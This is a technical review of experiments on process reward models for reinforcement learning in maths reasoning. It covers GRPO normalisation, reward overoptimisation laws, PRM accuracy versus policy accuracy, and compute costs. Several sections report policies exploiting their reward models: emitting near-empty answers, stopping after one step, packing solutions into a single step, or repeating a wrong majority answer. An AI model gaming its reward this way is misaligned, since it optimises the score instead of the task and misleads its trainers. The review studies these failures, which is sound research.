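These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on only six data points, one of which is the squeezed model that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers both fall from the first row to the last, so those runs can't show which mattered. Comparing learned reward models with the true reward is a better test. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward,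 which has a lower variance. In longer runs, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the wide model's advantage. In the example, the two models then produce policy updates of almost equal size, and average true quality rises about 19% faster with the narrow model because it ranks outputs better. Any uniform rescaling of a group's rewards cancels in the same way. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a bonus in their GRPO code had almost no effect because it only doubled the reward of every correct output in a group.

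Low variance can still do harm under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise as well as any small length bias. Suppose small differences in wording shift a reward model's scores by 0.01. This changes an advantage by about 0.03 for the wide model and by about 0.9 for the narrow one, which is enough to reverse the order of neighbouring answers. The important measure under GRPO is therefore the spread due to real differences in quality relative to the spread due to everything else. Razin and colleagues note that multiplying all the rewards by a constant also amplifies noise in the estimated gradient. In their preliminary experiments, doing so didn't change the overall pattern.

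The main experiments put the reward models on a common overall scale but, unlike GRPO, didn't equalise the spread of rewards for each prompt. The original argument applies most directly to methods that don't divide rewards by their spread for each prompt, such as Dr. GRPO.

### From whole answers to steps

The bound on training time holds for any source of reward, so it also covers a return computed from step scores. The variance of that return depends on both the PRM and the rule for combining its scores. For example, if a PRM gives every step 0.99 in one ten-step answer and 0.95 in another, the two returns differ by 0.04 under the mean or minimum, 0.31 under the product and 0.4 under the sum.

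The result also suggests that step scores could help most on problems the policy rarely solves. A verifiable reward is perfectly accurate about final answers, but its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of success. That is 0.25 when the policy solves a problem half the time and about 0.01 when it solves it once in a hundred attempts. A PRM could provide useful variance on these hard problems, provided that its scores reflect real progress. The random scores in *PAPO* also varied between answers, but they reduced accuracy.

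When each step gets its own advantage, the relevant spread is in the scores of alternative next steps from the same partial solution. Complete answers soon diverge, so comparing their scores gives little information about this spread. Razin and colleagues' experiments don't measure it.

### How long a reward model stays useful

Measurements at the start of training also can't show when a reward model will stop being useful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with whole-answer reward models at OpenAI. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward. They trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning,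 the curve fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

True reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants for each reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain in true reward of 1.36. If β falls to 0.4, the peak moves to a divergence of 20 and the gain rises to 1.79. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so true reward peaked later and higher. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence.

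For best-of-n, the formula is R(d) = d(α − βd), and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for best-of-8 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Best-of-8 is therefore a mild test of a reward model, although divergences aren't directly comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which needs more KL for the same gain.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the fall. If the true reward and the errors were independent and normally distributed, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the true reward on average, though by less than the increase in score. The true reward can fall only if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if the reward model has systematic flaws that the policy can exploit. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in these respects. However, Gao and colleagues found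 weak evidence that, within their own family of reward models, those with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust. Standard measures may therefore work better for comparing reward models built in the same way than for comparing those built in different ways.

Later work extended these laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models leaned more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

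√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. They tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without reinforcement learning.

Nobody seems to have fitted such a law to PRMs used as training rewards. The closest results concern search and selection. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that a partial solution that cannot succeed becomes more likely to get a misleadingly high score as the reasoning gets deeper. According to *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), weaker evaluators, including PRMs, become more prone to picking wrong answers as the number of candidates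 grows from 16 to 64. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), larger PRMs improved accuracy with diminishing returns.

Tiwari and colleagues connect their training runs to the 2022 law, but the PRMs they compared differ in more than size, so the runs can't show whether a larger PRM delays the fall. I doubt one smooth curve would fit, because the combining rule would probably change α and β, and because PURE's mixed-reward run collapsed within five training steps after 360 steps without visible harm.

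### Are the best judges the best rewards?

Feng and colleagues found that models can learn to judge steps very well without step labels. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, scored 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench when prompted to check each solution. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5, and its 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3.

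Size explains part of the gap. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 53.0, well below the PRM of the same size. But Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on final answers alone, and its ProcessBench F1 rose along with its accuracy, often rising first. Some of the early rise in F1 could come from the base model learning to follow the judging instructions.

Models also judged solutions more accurately on problems they could solve. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, which had less training in reasoning, the figures were 73% and 31%. Harder problems may have solutions that are harder to check, so this doesn't prove that solving ability causes judging ability.

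These results show that a model can judge steps well without PRM training. Feng and colleagues used the judges only to choose among finished answers and never trained a policy on their scores, so the results can't show that step rewards are useless or that R1 would be a better source of rewards than a PRM. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM did no better overall than taking the most common answer. QwQ and R1 did slightly better when they judged their own answers, but on the 30-problem AIME tests the gain was usually one or two problems.

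Self-judging was also unreliable on hard problems, where a policy most needs guidance. QwQ wrote 64 answers to one Chinese olympiad problem, and three were right. It approved 53 of the 61 wrong answers (87%) and two of the three right ones (67%). Used as a reward, those verdicts would have pushed the policy slightly towards wrong answers, even though QwQ scored 83.7 on ProcessBench.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies on judges of different strengths, but for creative writing and with whole-answer comparisons. The policy wrote two stories, a judge picked the better one, and the update favoured that story. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with a reference judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained policies with higher peak ratings from the reference judge.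 One reasoning judge trained a better policy at an intermediate stage, when it was 79.2% accurate, than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge answered immediately, which may have favoured judges that did the same. Another model compared 80 pairs of stories from the resulting policies and preferred the story from the immediate judges' policies in 42, which is close to chance. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where their PRM that wrote critiques trained a more accurate policy than their PRM that gave only verdicts (41.1% against 34.0%).

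## Do better process reward models train better policies?

A process reward model (PRM) that is better at finding mistakes often trains a more accurate policy, but there are large exceptions. In the biggest comparison, the three PRMs that were best at finding mistakes also trained the three most accurate policies. In other experiments, a weaker PRM trained the better policy, or two PRMs that looked equally good beforehand behaved very differently in training. There is much less evidence on answer length, because only one of the main experiments reports it. There, replacing the PRM changed how the policy exploited the reward, and therefore how much it wrote.

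### Four experiments with interchangeable reward models

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares seven PRMs, more than any of the other experiments. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained for one pass over 8,000 mathematics problems. A program checked its final answers, and the PRM supplied the reward only when all eight answers to a problem were wrong. Each step's reward was then its own standardised score, without the scores of later steps added. Six of the PRMs started from Qwen3-4B and differed in their labels and training objectives. The seventh, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, was trained on far more step-labelled data.

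The paper's own method, reasoning state propagation (RSP), treats a partial solution as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For each step, the PRM predicts a break probability α, that the step turns a valid solution into an invalid one, and a repair probability β, that it fixes an invalid one. The score is the probability that the solution is valid after step t:

p_t = p_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) × β_t

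In one solution that simplifies 7/√75, the score is 0.987 before the fourth step, which wrongly claims to cancel a factor of 7. For that step, α is 0.600 and β is 0.358, so the score falls to 0.399. The next step correctly simplifies √75. Its α is 0.018 and its β is 0.682, so the score rises to 0.802. Because the last score depends on every earlier step, the PRM can learn from final outcomes as well as step labels.

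In their ScalePRM experiments, Rahman and colleagues compared three reward models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first gives only a verdict on the whole answer, the second marks each step before giving a verdict, and the third also explains each mark. To make the labels, a larger model judged every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In every case, the policy's reward came from the final verdict, so there were no step scores to combine.

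Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested whether a PRM needs labels at all. Their PRM, uPRM, learns from the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives to a "+" or "−" after each step. Suppose it gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after the first step of a two-step solution and 0.3 after the second. The three possible verdicts then have these scores:

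first step wrong: log 0.1 = −2.30

second step wrong: log 0.9 + log 0.7 = −0.46

no mistake: log 0.9 + log 0.3 = −1.31

The most plausible verdict is that the second step is wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 13 solutions together, so that earlier solutions served as examples for later ones, and trained uPRM to choose verdicts with high joint scores. A correction term stopped it from giving nearly every solution the same verdict. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM from the same model on the same PRM800K solutions, but with the human labels. They then trained three policies with PURE's approximation to the minimum step score, using three random seeds for each reward.

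*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. One rewrites correct steps to introduce mistakes, and the other, the PRM, judges whether each step is correct. The first is rewarded when the PRM accepts a wrong step, and the PRM is rewarded for judging correctly, so the mistakes become subtler as the PRM improves. Juneja and colleagues used this adversarially trained PRM (APRM) to train Gemma-3-12B by GRPO, and compared it with a PRM trained on labels from a tree search (ReST-MCTS). In both cases, they summed the PRM's probabilities over all steps and added a reward for a correct final answer.

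The table gives the main results. The score before training is ProcessBench F1 for RSP and ScalePRM, and best-of-8 accuracy for uPRM. For APRM, it is Gemma's accuracy when the PRM guided its choice of steps, without reinforcement learning. Each experiment used a different set of tests, so accuracies are comparable only within an experiment.

| Experiment | Policy | Source of reward | Score before training | Accuracy after training |
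|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 70.5 | 63.3% |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | PRM trained with RSP | 65.8 | 65.4% |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | PRM from step labels and final outcomes | 61.5 | 63.1% |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | PRM from step labels only | 56.6 | 59.0% |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | PRM that models where the first error occurs | 46.3 | 61.1% |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | PRM from final outcomes only | 37.6 | 62.9% |
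| RSP | Qwen3-4B | PRM from step labels and its own confident guesses | 2.1 | 61.8% |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | Known answers only | – | 63.0% |
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM that explains its marks | 65.7 | 41.1% |
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM that only marks steps | 67.5 | 34.0% |
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome reward model | – | 33.5% |
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Known answers only | – | 38.0% |
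| uPRM | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised PRM | 60.0% | 45.8%, before collapse |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | uPRM | 60.1% | 47.3% |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Known answers only | – | 43.2% |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised PRM | 60.0% | Collapsed too early to test |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | uPRM | 60.1% | 54.3% |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Known answers only | – | 52.6% |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised PRM | 60.0% | Collapsed too early to test |
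| uPRM | Qwen2.5-7B | uPRM | 60.1% | 48.6%, before collapse |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Known answers only | – | 47.7% |
| APRM | Gemma-3-12B | PRM from tree search | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| APRM | Gemma-3-12B | Adversarially trained PRM | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| APRM | Gemma-3-12B | Known answers only | – | 49.8% |

Only Gadetsky and colleagues report results from several seeds. A difference of a point or two elsewhere in the table could easily be chance.

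### Does finding mistakes predict accuracy?

Across the seven PRMs in the RSP experiment, F1 and final accuracy have a moderately strong rank correlation of 0.64, but seven points are too few to be confident in it.

The PRM trained only on step labels is the main exception. Its F1 of 56.6 is respectable, but its policy ended at 59.0%, slightly below the 59.2% it started with and four points below training on known answers alone. That is a large loss for a PRM that supplied the reward only when every answer was wrong. The PRM with an F1 of 2.1 did less harm. It was also nearly useless for choosing among finished answers, averaging 66.1% compared with 64.4% for a single answer. Its scores probably contained little information, and such scores can do less damage than scores that are wrong in a consistent direction.

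Two other tests matched the training results somewhat better. The rank correlation with final accuracy is 0.86 for best-of-N and 0.82 for beam search, in which the PRM compares 32 partial solutions at a time and keeps the best four. The difference from 0.64 could be chance, but beam search should be informative because it tests whether the PRM can choose between possible next steps. That is close to what a policy learns from when each step has its own reward. ProcessBench only tests whether the PRM can find the first error in a finished solution.

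A second result from the same paper supports this explanation. Training the RSP PRM on more examples labelled only by final outcome, while keeping the step labels fixed, hardly changed its ProcessBench F1 or best-of-N accuracy. But it raised beam-search accuracy from about 69% to over 72%, and the trained policy's accuracy from about 63.2% to 65.8%.

F1 may be more useful for comparing PRMs built in nearly the same way. The paper also tests six weakened versions of RSP. Across these and the full version, the ordinary correlation between F1 and final accuracy is 0.74, compared with 0.28 across the seven different PRMs. Even among versions of RSP, a larger drop in F1 didn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Preventing the final outcome from training earlier steps lowered F1 by 4.0 points but policy accuracy by only 1.2 points, while removing the repair probability lowered F1 by 1.3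 points and accuracy by 2.2 points.

Changing only the size of a PRM is a cleaner test, since the labels and objective stay the same. RSP improved on all four measures, including the accuracy of the trained policy, as its base model grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with outcome reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters in *Does RLHF Scale?*. The larger reward model also produced a better policy, but the gain was much smaller than in best-of-N selection. Tests that only involve choosing among answers can therefore exaggerate how much a better reward model will help in training.

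### Better than another PRM, or better than no PRM?

The comparison between PRMs in the RSP experiment is more convincing than the comparison with known answers alone. RSP's policy averaged 2.4 points more than the policy trained with known answers alone, but all of that lead comes from AIME, a very small test on which RSP's policy scored 38.9% and the other scored 23.3%. On the other five tests, RSP's policy averaged 70.7% and the other averaged 70.9%.

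Leaving out AIME doesn't change the order of the seven PRMs, and their averages range from 67.4% for the PRM trained only on step labels to 70.7% for RSP. So choosing a better PRM may have avoided a loss of about three points without improving on using no PRM.

This result is plausible when the PRM supplies the reward only for groups in which every answer is wrong. In these groups, a score above the group's average makes a wrong answer, or part of one, more likely. A good PRM may reward useful steps in these answers, but if the PRM is bad, there is no reward for a correct answer to offset its errors.

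### The best error detector can be a bad reward

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has the highest F1 in the RSP comparison, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.3 points higher than the one trained on known answers. The policy trained with the PRM did not collapse in that comparison, but when Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on this PRM's scores alone, it ended up writing one opening sentence and no solution.

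The PRM's role in each experiment may help explain the different outcomes. In the RSP experiment, the answer check determined the reward whenever at least one of the eight answers was right, so an empty answer would always score lower than a correct one. Tiwari and colleagues had no such check, and their policy could solve almost none of the problems anyway. Their policy, which combined rule and PRM scores at each step, also differed in other ways, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of the check.

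A PRM that is better at detecting errors can also train a worse policy, even when the rest of the training setup is the same. In the *VeriGate* experiments that used the product of step scores, the Math-Shepherd PRM trained a much more accurate policy than Qwen's PRM, although it is much worse at finding mistakes. One possible reason is that Math-Shepherd estimates the chance of success, whereas Qwen's PRM detects errors and can give a high score to a harmless sentence that makes no progress. But the two PRMs differ in other respects, and nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical PRMs on the two kinds of label.

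ProcessBench doesn't detect this weakness because its solutions are genuine attempts at the problems, so a PRM can get a perfect score even if it wouldn't mark down an answer that contains no attempt. Such answers would be easy to add, along with solutions to the wrong problem and correct solutions with dozens of filler steps. A PRM that failed these tests would be a risky main reward, even with a high F1.

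A larger PRM doesn't fix the problem by itself either. When Ye and colleagues used ReasonFlux-PRM as the only reward, accuracy collapsed with both the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions. CoLD's length correction made the same family of PRMs a better reward, but it also added a direct penalty for every token.

### Two PRMs with the same score and different failures

uPRM and its supervised counterpart were almost exactly equal in best-of-8 selection, at 60.1% and 60.0%. This test is too blunt to say much, since all ten PRMs that Gadetsky and colleagues compared scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

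On ProcessBench, uPRM's F1 was 58.3 on grade-school problems, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems. Its average was 48.4, compared with 37.2 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when it judged each solution separately. The paper gives no ProcessBench score for the supervised PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may locate mistakes less accurately than the best supervised PRMs, and its average is well below the 56.5 of an older Qwen PRM also trained on PRM800K.

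In training, the supervised PRM was much easier to exploit. Its runs collapsed for all three policies, both when it was the only reward and when known answers provided an additional reward on 10% of the problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened within 50 updates. uPRM's runs collapsed only for Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the known answers, while both specialised maths policies completed all 532 updates.

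The known answers helped less here than in PURE's own experiments, where a similar mixture kept training stable. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the supervised PRM's run collapsed earlier with the known answers than without them. Adding a few known answers therefore does not reliably fix a PRM that the policy can easily exploit.

uPRM's policies were also more accurate than those trained on known answers, by 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. The first gain is fairly convincing because accuracy rose by at least three points on each of the three tests. The last is small, and for that policy Gadetsky and colleagues had to use a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

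The difference between the two PRMs is less clear for accuracy than for stability. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has results for both PRMs as the sole reward, and there uPRM leads by 1.5 points. Most of that lead comes from Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems, where uPRM scored 31.8% and the supervised PRM 27.8%. On MATH-500, the supervised PRM scored slightly higher, 74.7% to 73.5%. The supervised PRM's results also come from checkpoints saved before the collapse, so they show the accuracy the policy could reach if training were stopped in time.

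### How the PRM changed answer length

Both PRMs made Qwen2.5-7B's answers much shorter, but in different ways. With the supervised PRM, the answers shrank to almost nothing after about 30 updates. When asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, the policy wrote only two line breaks. Such answers earned a reward of about 0.65.

With uPRM, the policy collapsed after about 100 updates but still began the problem. It wrote that the absolute value gave two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and then stopped. This step is correct and earned 0.99, and adding steps could only lower the minimum score.

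Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM to find out whether the labels or the training method had caused the difference. They trained it in the same way as the supervised PRM, but with labels produced by uPRM. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this PRM too, this time by writing a complete solution as one long step. For one inequality, it found the largest whole number that satisfied it, checked that number, and checked that the next one failed, all in one step.

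This is unusually good evidence that the PRM itself affects length. The three PRMs started from the same model, learned from the same solutions, and were used with the same policy and combining rule. Yet depending on the PRM, the policy ended up writing almost nothing, a single sentence, or a full solution in one block. The result also suggests, as Gadetsky and colleagues conclude, that the kind of exploit that develops depends more on the labels than on the training method. However, their evidence for the third PRM comes from one policy, and they don't explain which feature of the labels is responsible.

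None of the scores measured before training would have predicted these lengths. Best-of-8 accuracy was the same for uPRM and the supervised PRM, and F1 doesn't distinguish between a short correct step and a complete solution. The length curves also need careful interpretation, because a policy that writes the full solution in one step exploits the step format but may still give the reader a good answer.

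RSP, ScalePRM and APRM report rankings but not answer lengths or the share of unfinished answers. RSP limited answers to 4,096 tokens during training and ScalePRM limited them to 2,048, so some of the differences in accuracy may come from how well each policy learned to finish within the limit.

### When the form of the reward changes as well

ScalePRM looks like a clear case of a worse PRM training a better policy. The PRM that explains its marks has a lower F1 than the one that doesn't (65.7 compared with 67.5), but the policy it trained was 7.1 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to richer feedback from the explanations.

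The policy receives only a single verdict, not those explanations, so they can help only by making the verdict more accurate. F1 measures how well a PRM locates the first mistake, but a more relevant measure for this experiment would be how often the final verdict is correct on the policy's own answers.

The PRM that only marks steps (34.0%) did about as well as the outcome reward model (33.5%). Marking steps therefore added little unless the PRM also wrote explanations. An outcome reward model that reasons about the whole answer before judging it would be a useful control. If it matched the best PRM, the gain would come from reasoning rather than from checking individual steps.

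The size of the gap also depends on the evaluation. The figures in the table are averages over three tests. Rahman and colleagues also sampled 16 answers per problem on six tests, and the averages were 45.2% for the PRM with explanations, 40.3% for the PRM without them and 41.4% for known answers. When the policies gave only their most probable answer, the figures were 47.4%, 44.1% and 43.9%. The PRM with explanations scores highest in all three evaluations, but its lead over the other PRM varies from 3.3 to 7.1 points. The other PRM ranges from four points worse than known answers to about equal.

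Accuracy stayed at its starting level of 29.7% when rewards were assigned by coin flip, so it is unlikely that just any reward would have produced these gains. Majority voting also failed to replace a trained PRM. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers for agreeing with the most common answer among 16 samples, the policy learned to write the same wrong answer every time, and training collapsed after 150 steps. Majority voting had worked well for producing the PRM's labels, where the policy couldn't influence the vote.

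Rahman and colleagues could have made a cleaner comparison with models they already had. They trained PRMs on labels from six procedures, and among the PRMs that write explanations, F1 ranged from 59.8 to 65.7. But they used only the best version of each type in reinforcement learning. Training policies on the others would show whether a higher F1 improves the policy when the form of the reward stays the same.

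The reverse experiment kept the PRM fixed and changed the reward. Selective Advantage, which uses the step marks to decide which parts of an answer to reinforce, reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. This 2.9-point gap is about as large as the best PRM's lead over known answers in the same evaluation. When papers test different PRMs with different rewards, differences in their results could therefore come as much from the rewards as from the PRMs.

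The APRM experiment used the same reward formula for both PRMs, but that formula makes the comparison hard to interpret. Juneja and colleagues summed the step probabilities, so a PRM that generally gives higher scores also adds more reward for each extra step. Suppose a correct final answer adds 1 to the reward. Two filler steps add 1.8 if the PRM gives each 0.9, but only 1.0 if it gives each 0.5. Two PRMs that rank every step in the same order could therefore give the policy very different incentives to write longer solutions.

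The adversarial training doesn't obviously protect against this. The opponent gets no reward for a step that is true but useless, and a filter requires each altered step to be between half and twice the length of the original and fairly close to it in wording. So the PRM learns about subtle errors, but not about empty answers or long runs of filler.

Even so, APRM's policy was more accurate than the one trained on the tree-search PRM on all five tests, including by 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. APRM was also better at judging steps in an annotated sample from PRM800K, which makes this the clearest example in the table of a better PRM training a better policy. The reward didn't cause the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw with summed scores, perhaps because Juneja and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights,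 with a low learning rate and a fairly strong KL penalty. But without answer lengths, we can't rule out that some of the extra accuracy came from longer answers.

### A step reward without mistakes

Synthetic problems make it possible to remove the PRM's mistakes entirely. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 107 million parameters on generated stories about people, objects and family relationships. The tasks include working out who has an object after a series of events (deduction), inferring a missing earlier event (abduction), finding a rule, and transferring a relationship from one pair of people to another.

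A program knows the correct answer and the correct reasoning for every task, so it can compute the reward exactly:

reward = 0.8P + 0.2A if the answer is right, and 0 otherwise

A is 1 if the answer is right, and P is 1 if the complete reasoning also matches the reference. A right answer earns 1 with sound reasoning and 0.2 with faulty reasoning, while a wrong answer earns nothing, even if the reasoning is plausible. The policy can't increase its reward by producing text that a learned model overrates.

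Even with this reward, training didn't improve the policy everywhere. Zhu and colleagues compared 15 training mixtures covering different ranges of difficulty. On three of the four kinds of task, the gains outside the trained range were about 50–70% of those inside it. On abduction, performance outside the trained range fell below its level before reinforcement learning, and the decline was statistically significant for six of the ten mixtures they tested. Mixtures that varied both the length of the reasoning and the number of distracting details generally did better than those that varied only one.

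In these results, a problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 sampled solutions had both the right answer and the right reasoning. On the tasks about transferring relationships, the policy became much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its success rate over 128 attempts rose much less, so exact rewards had mostly made it better at producing solutions it could already find.

The models are tiny, the tasks are artificial, and the main runs vary the training data rather than the accuracy of the reward. P also scores the reasoning as a whole, so a solution with one faulty step gets the same 0.2 as one whose reasoning is wrong throughout. The experiment therefore can't show how much a perfect score for every step would help. But it does show that a policy can get worse at some problems even when its reward model makes no mistakes, so a better PRM can't make up for a training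 set that leaves out what the policy will later need.

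## Are step scores worth their computing cost?

Step scores based on sampled continuations are probably not worth the compute, at least for small models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They may improve each update slightly, but the same compute allows many more updates based on final answers alone, which lead to a more accurate policy. Scores from a learned PRM take much less compute, so they could still be worthwhile, but there is far less evidence on how they perform when total compute is equal.

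### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Most of the experiments described so far compare training methods after similar numbers of updates or passes through the data, without accounting for how much compute each update uses. Singh and colleagues instead compared methods at matched compute, giving each method the same amount. They measured compute both in generated tokens, including those used only to compute a reward, and in GPU time. They made 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. They wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, but kept these plans in their own files rather than in a public registry. Many of the runs test ways of choosing training problems. The step-reward experiments at matched compute use only the four Qwen models.

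Their main step reward comes from sampled continuations instead of a PRM. They cut each answer at five fixed points into six segments, and the policy writes four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that cut, as in Math-Shepherd's soft labels. Each segment's reward is the change in this estimate over the segment. They add this reward to GRPO's usual advantage for the final answer.

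The continuations are the main cost. A continuation from the first cut is nearly as long as the answer and one from the last cut is short, so the average is about half an answer. Twenty continuations therefore use as many tokens as ten more answers, or 10/11 of the total. This matches the 91% that Singh and colleagues measured. In general, an answer with n equal segments and k continuations per cut needs

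k × (n − 1) / 2

extra answers' worth of tokens. To break even in tokens here, the step reward would have to reach the same accuracy in about an eleventh as many updates.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates when rewarding only final answers, but only 50 with the step reward.

| What is equal | Accuracy with the step reward, compared with final answers alone |
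|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |
| GPU time | −7.8 points |

The gap is smaller when the runs are compared at equal GPU time, because generating a token takes less time than training on it. The continuations are generated in large batches and then discarded without being used for training. The step-reward run used up its tokens in 0.14 hours and the outcome-only run in 0.43 hours. The −7.8 figure compares the two runs at 0.14 hours.

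Answer length probably explains much of the original deficit. The policy could write at most 380 tokens, and 73% of its answers hit this limit before training, so part of what it learned in each run was to finish in time. In a repeat with twelve new seeds, 22% of answers still hit the limit after outcome-only training, compared with 67% after training with the step reward. When the limit was 768 tokens, only 20% hit it at the start, and the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points. Three Qwen3 models, with three seeds each and the longer limit, had deficits of 8 to 10 points.

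The small lead at equal updates is also fragile. It was measured after 50 updates, early in training. In a separate experiment with a higher learning rate, adding the step reward with a small weight showed no sign of improving on outcome-only training, and results over 14 seeds were within three points of it.

### Cheaper ways to estimate progress

Using fewer continuations helps. The table gives results from the twelve new seeds, in which outcome-only training made 599 updates.

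| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

A single continuation gives a crude estimate, either 0 or 1, but the errors mostly average out over a batch. Singh and colleagues estimate that, with four continuations per cut, random variation among them accounted for only about 4% of the update's average squared size. The extra continuations therefore added little precision.

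These comparisons stop when the step-reward run has used up its tokens, so they can't show whether it would catch up later. Another study ran every method for 1.29 hours on an A100 GPU, the time outcome-only training needed to use its token budget. It used eight seeds and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens. The step reward with four continuations ended 3.3 points behind outcome-only training. With one continuation it ended 1.1 points behind, but the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +0.5, so this could be a small loss or a tie.

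The same study tested two ways of getting more out of each sample. The first, modelled on VinePPO, used only the changes in estimated success as advantages and took four optimisation steps per batch. It also ended 1.1 points behind. The second trained on the continuations instead of discarding them. It ended 5.2 points behind because each round of training took 45 seconds instead of 6.

VinePPO did better in its original experiments, where it reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and also beat GRPO. Those experiments used nine continuations at every reasoning step, models already fine-tuned on the task, and a different training recipe. The variant tested here is an adaptation, so its result doesn't disprove the original one.

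A learned critic needs no continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the chance of success from the policy's hidden states, and refitted it throughout training on earlier answers. One version of their method credited each segment with the change in predicted success, and the other subtracted the prediction from the final reward as a baseline. Over 24 seeds, the first version ended 0.4 points behind outcome-only training at equal tokens, and the second ended 0.7 points ahead. But fitting and running the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the two versions trailed outcome-only training by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

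The first version also made answers shorter, by 16% on the Qwen3 models and 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, without a clear change in accuracy at equal tokens. This is one of the few signs in these experiments that step credit can shorten answers. The critic was weak. At the start of training, its squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.076 for always predicting the average. A better critic that used the same compute might help more.

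Choosing better problems was a more effective use of compute. At each update, another regression predicted the policy's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems, and training used mainly those with predictions closest to one half. At equal tokens, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8, but the other four models showed no significant gain when they trained on the same set of problems. Outcome-only training with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these gains. A PRM that beats an untuned baseline by a point or two may therefore add no more than a better learning rate would.

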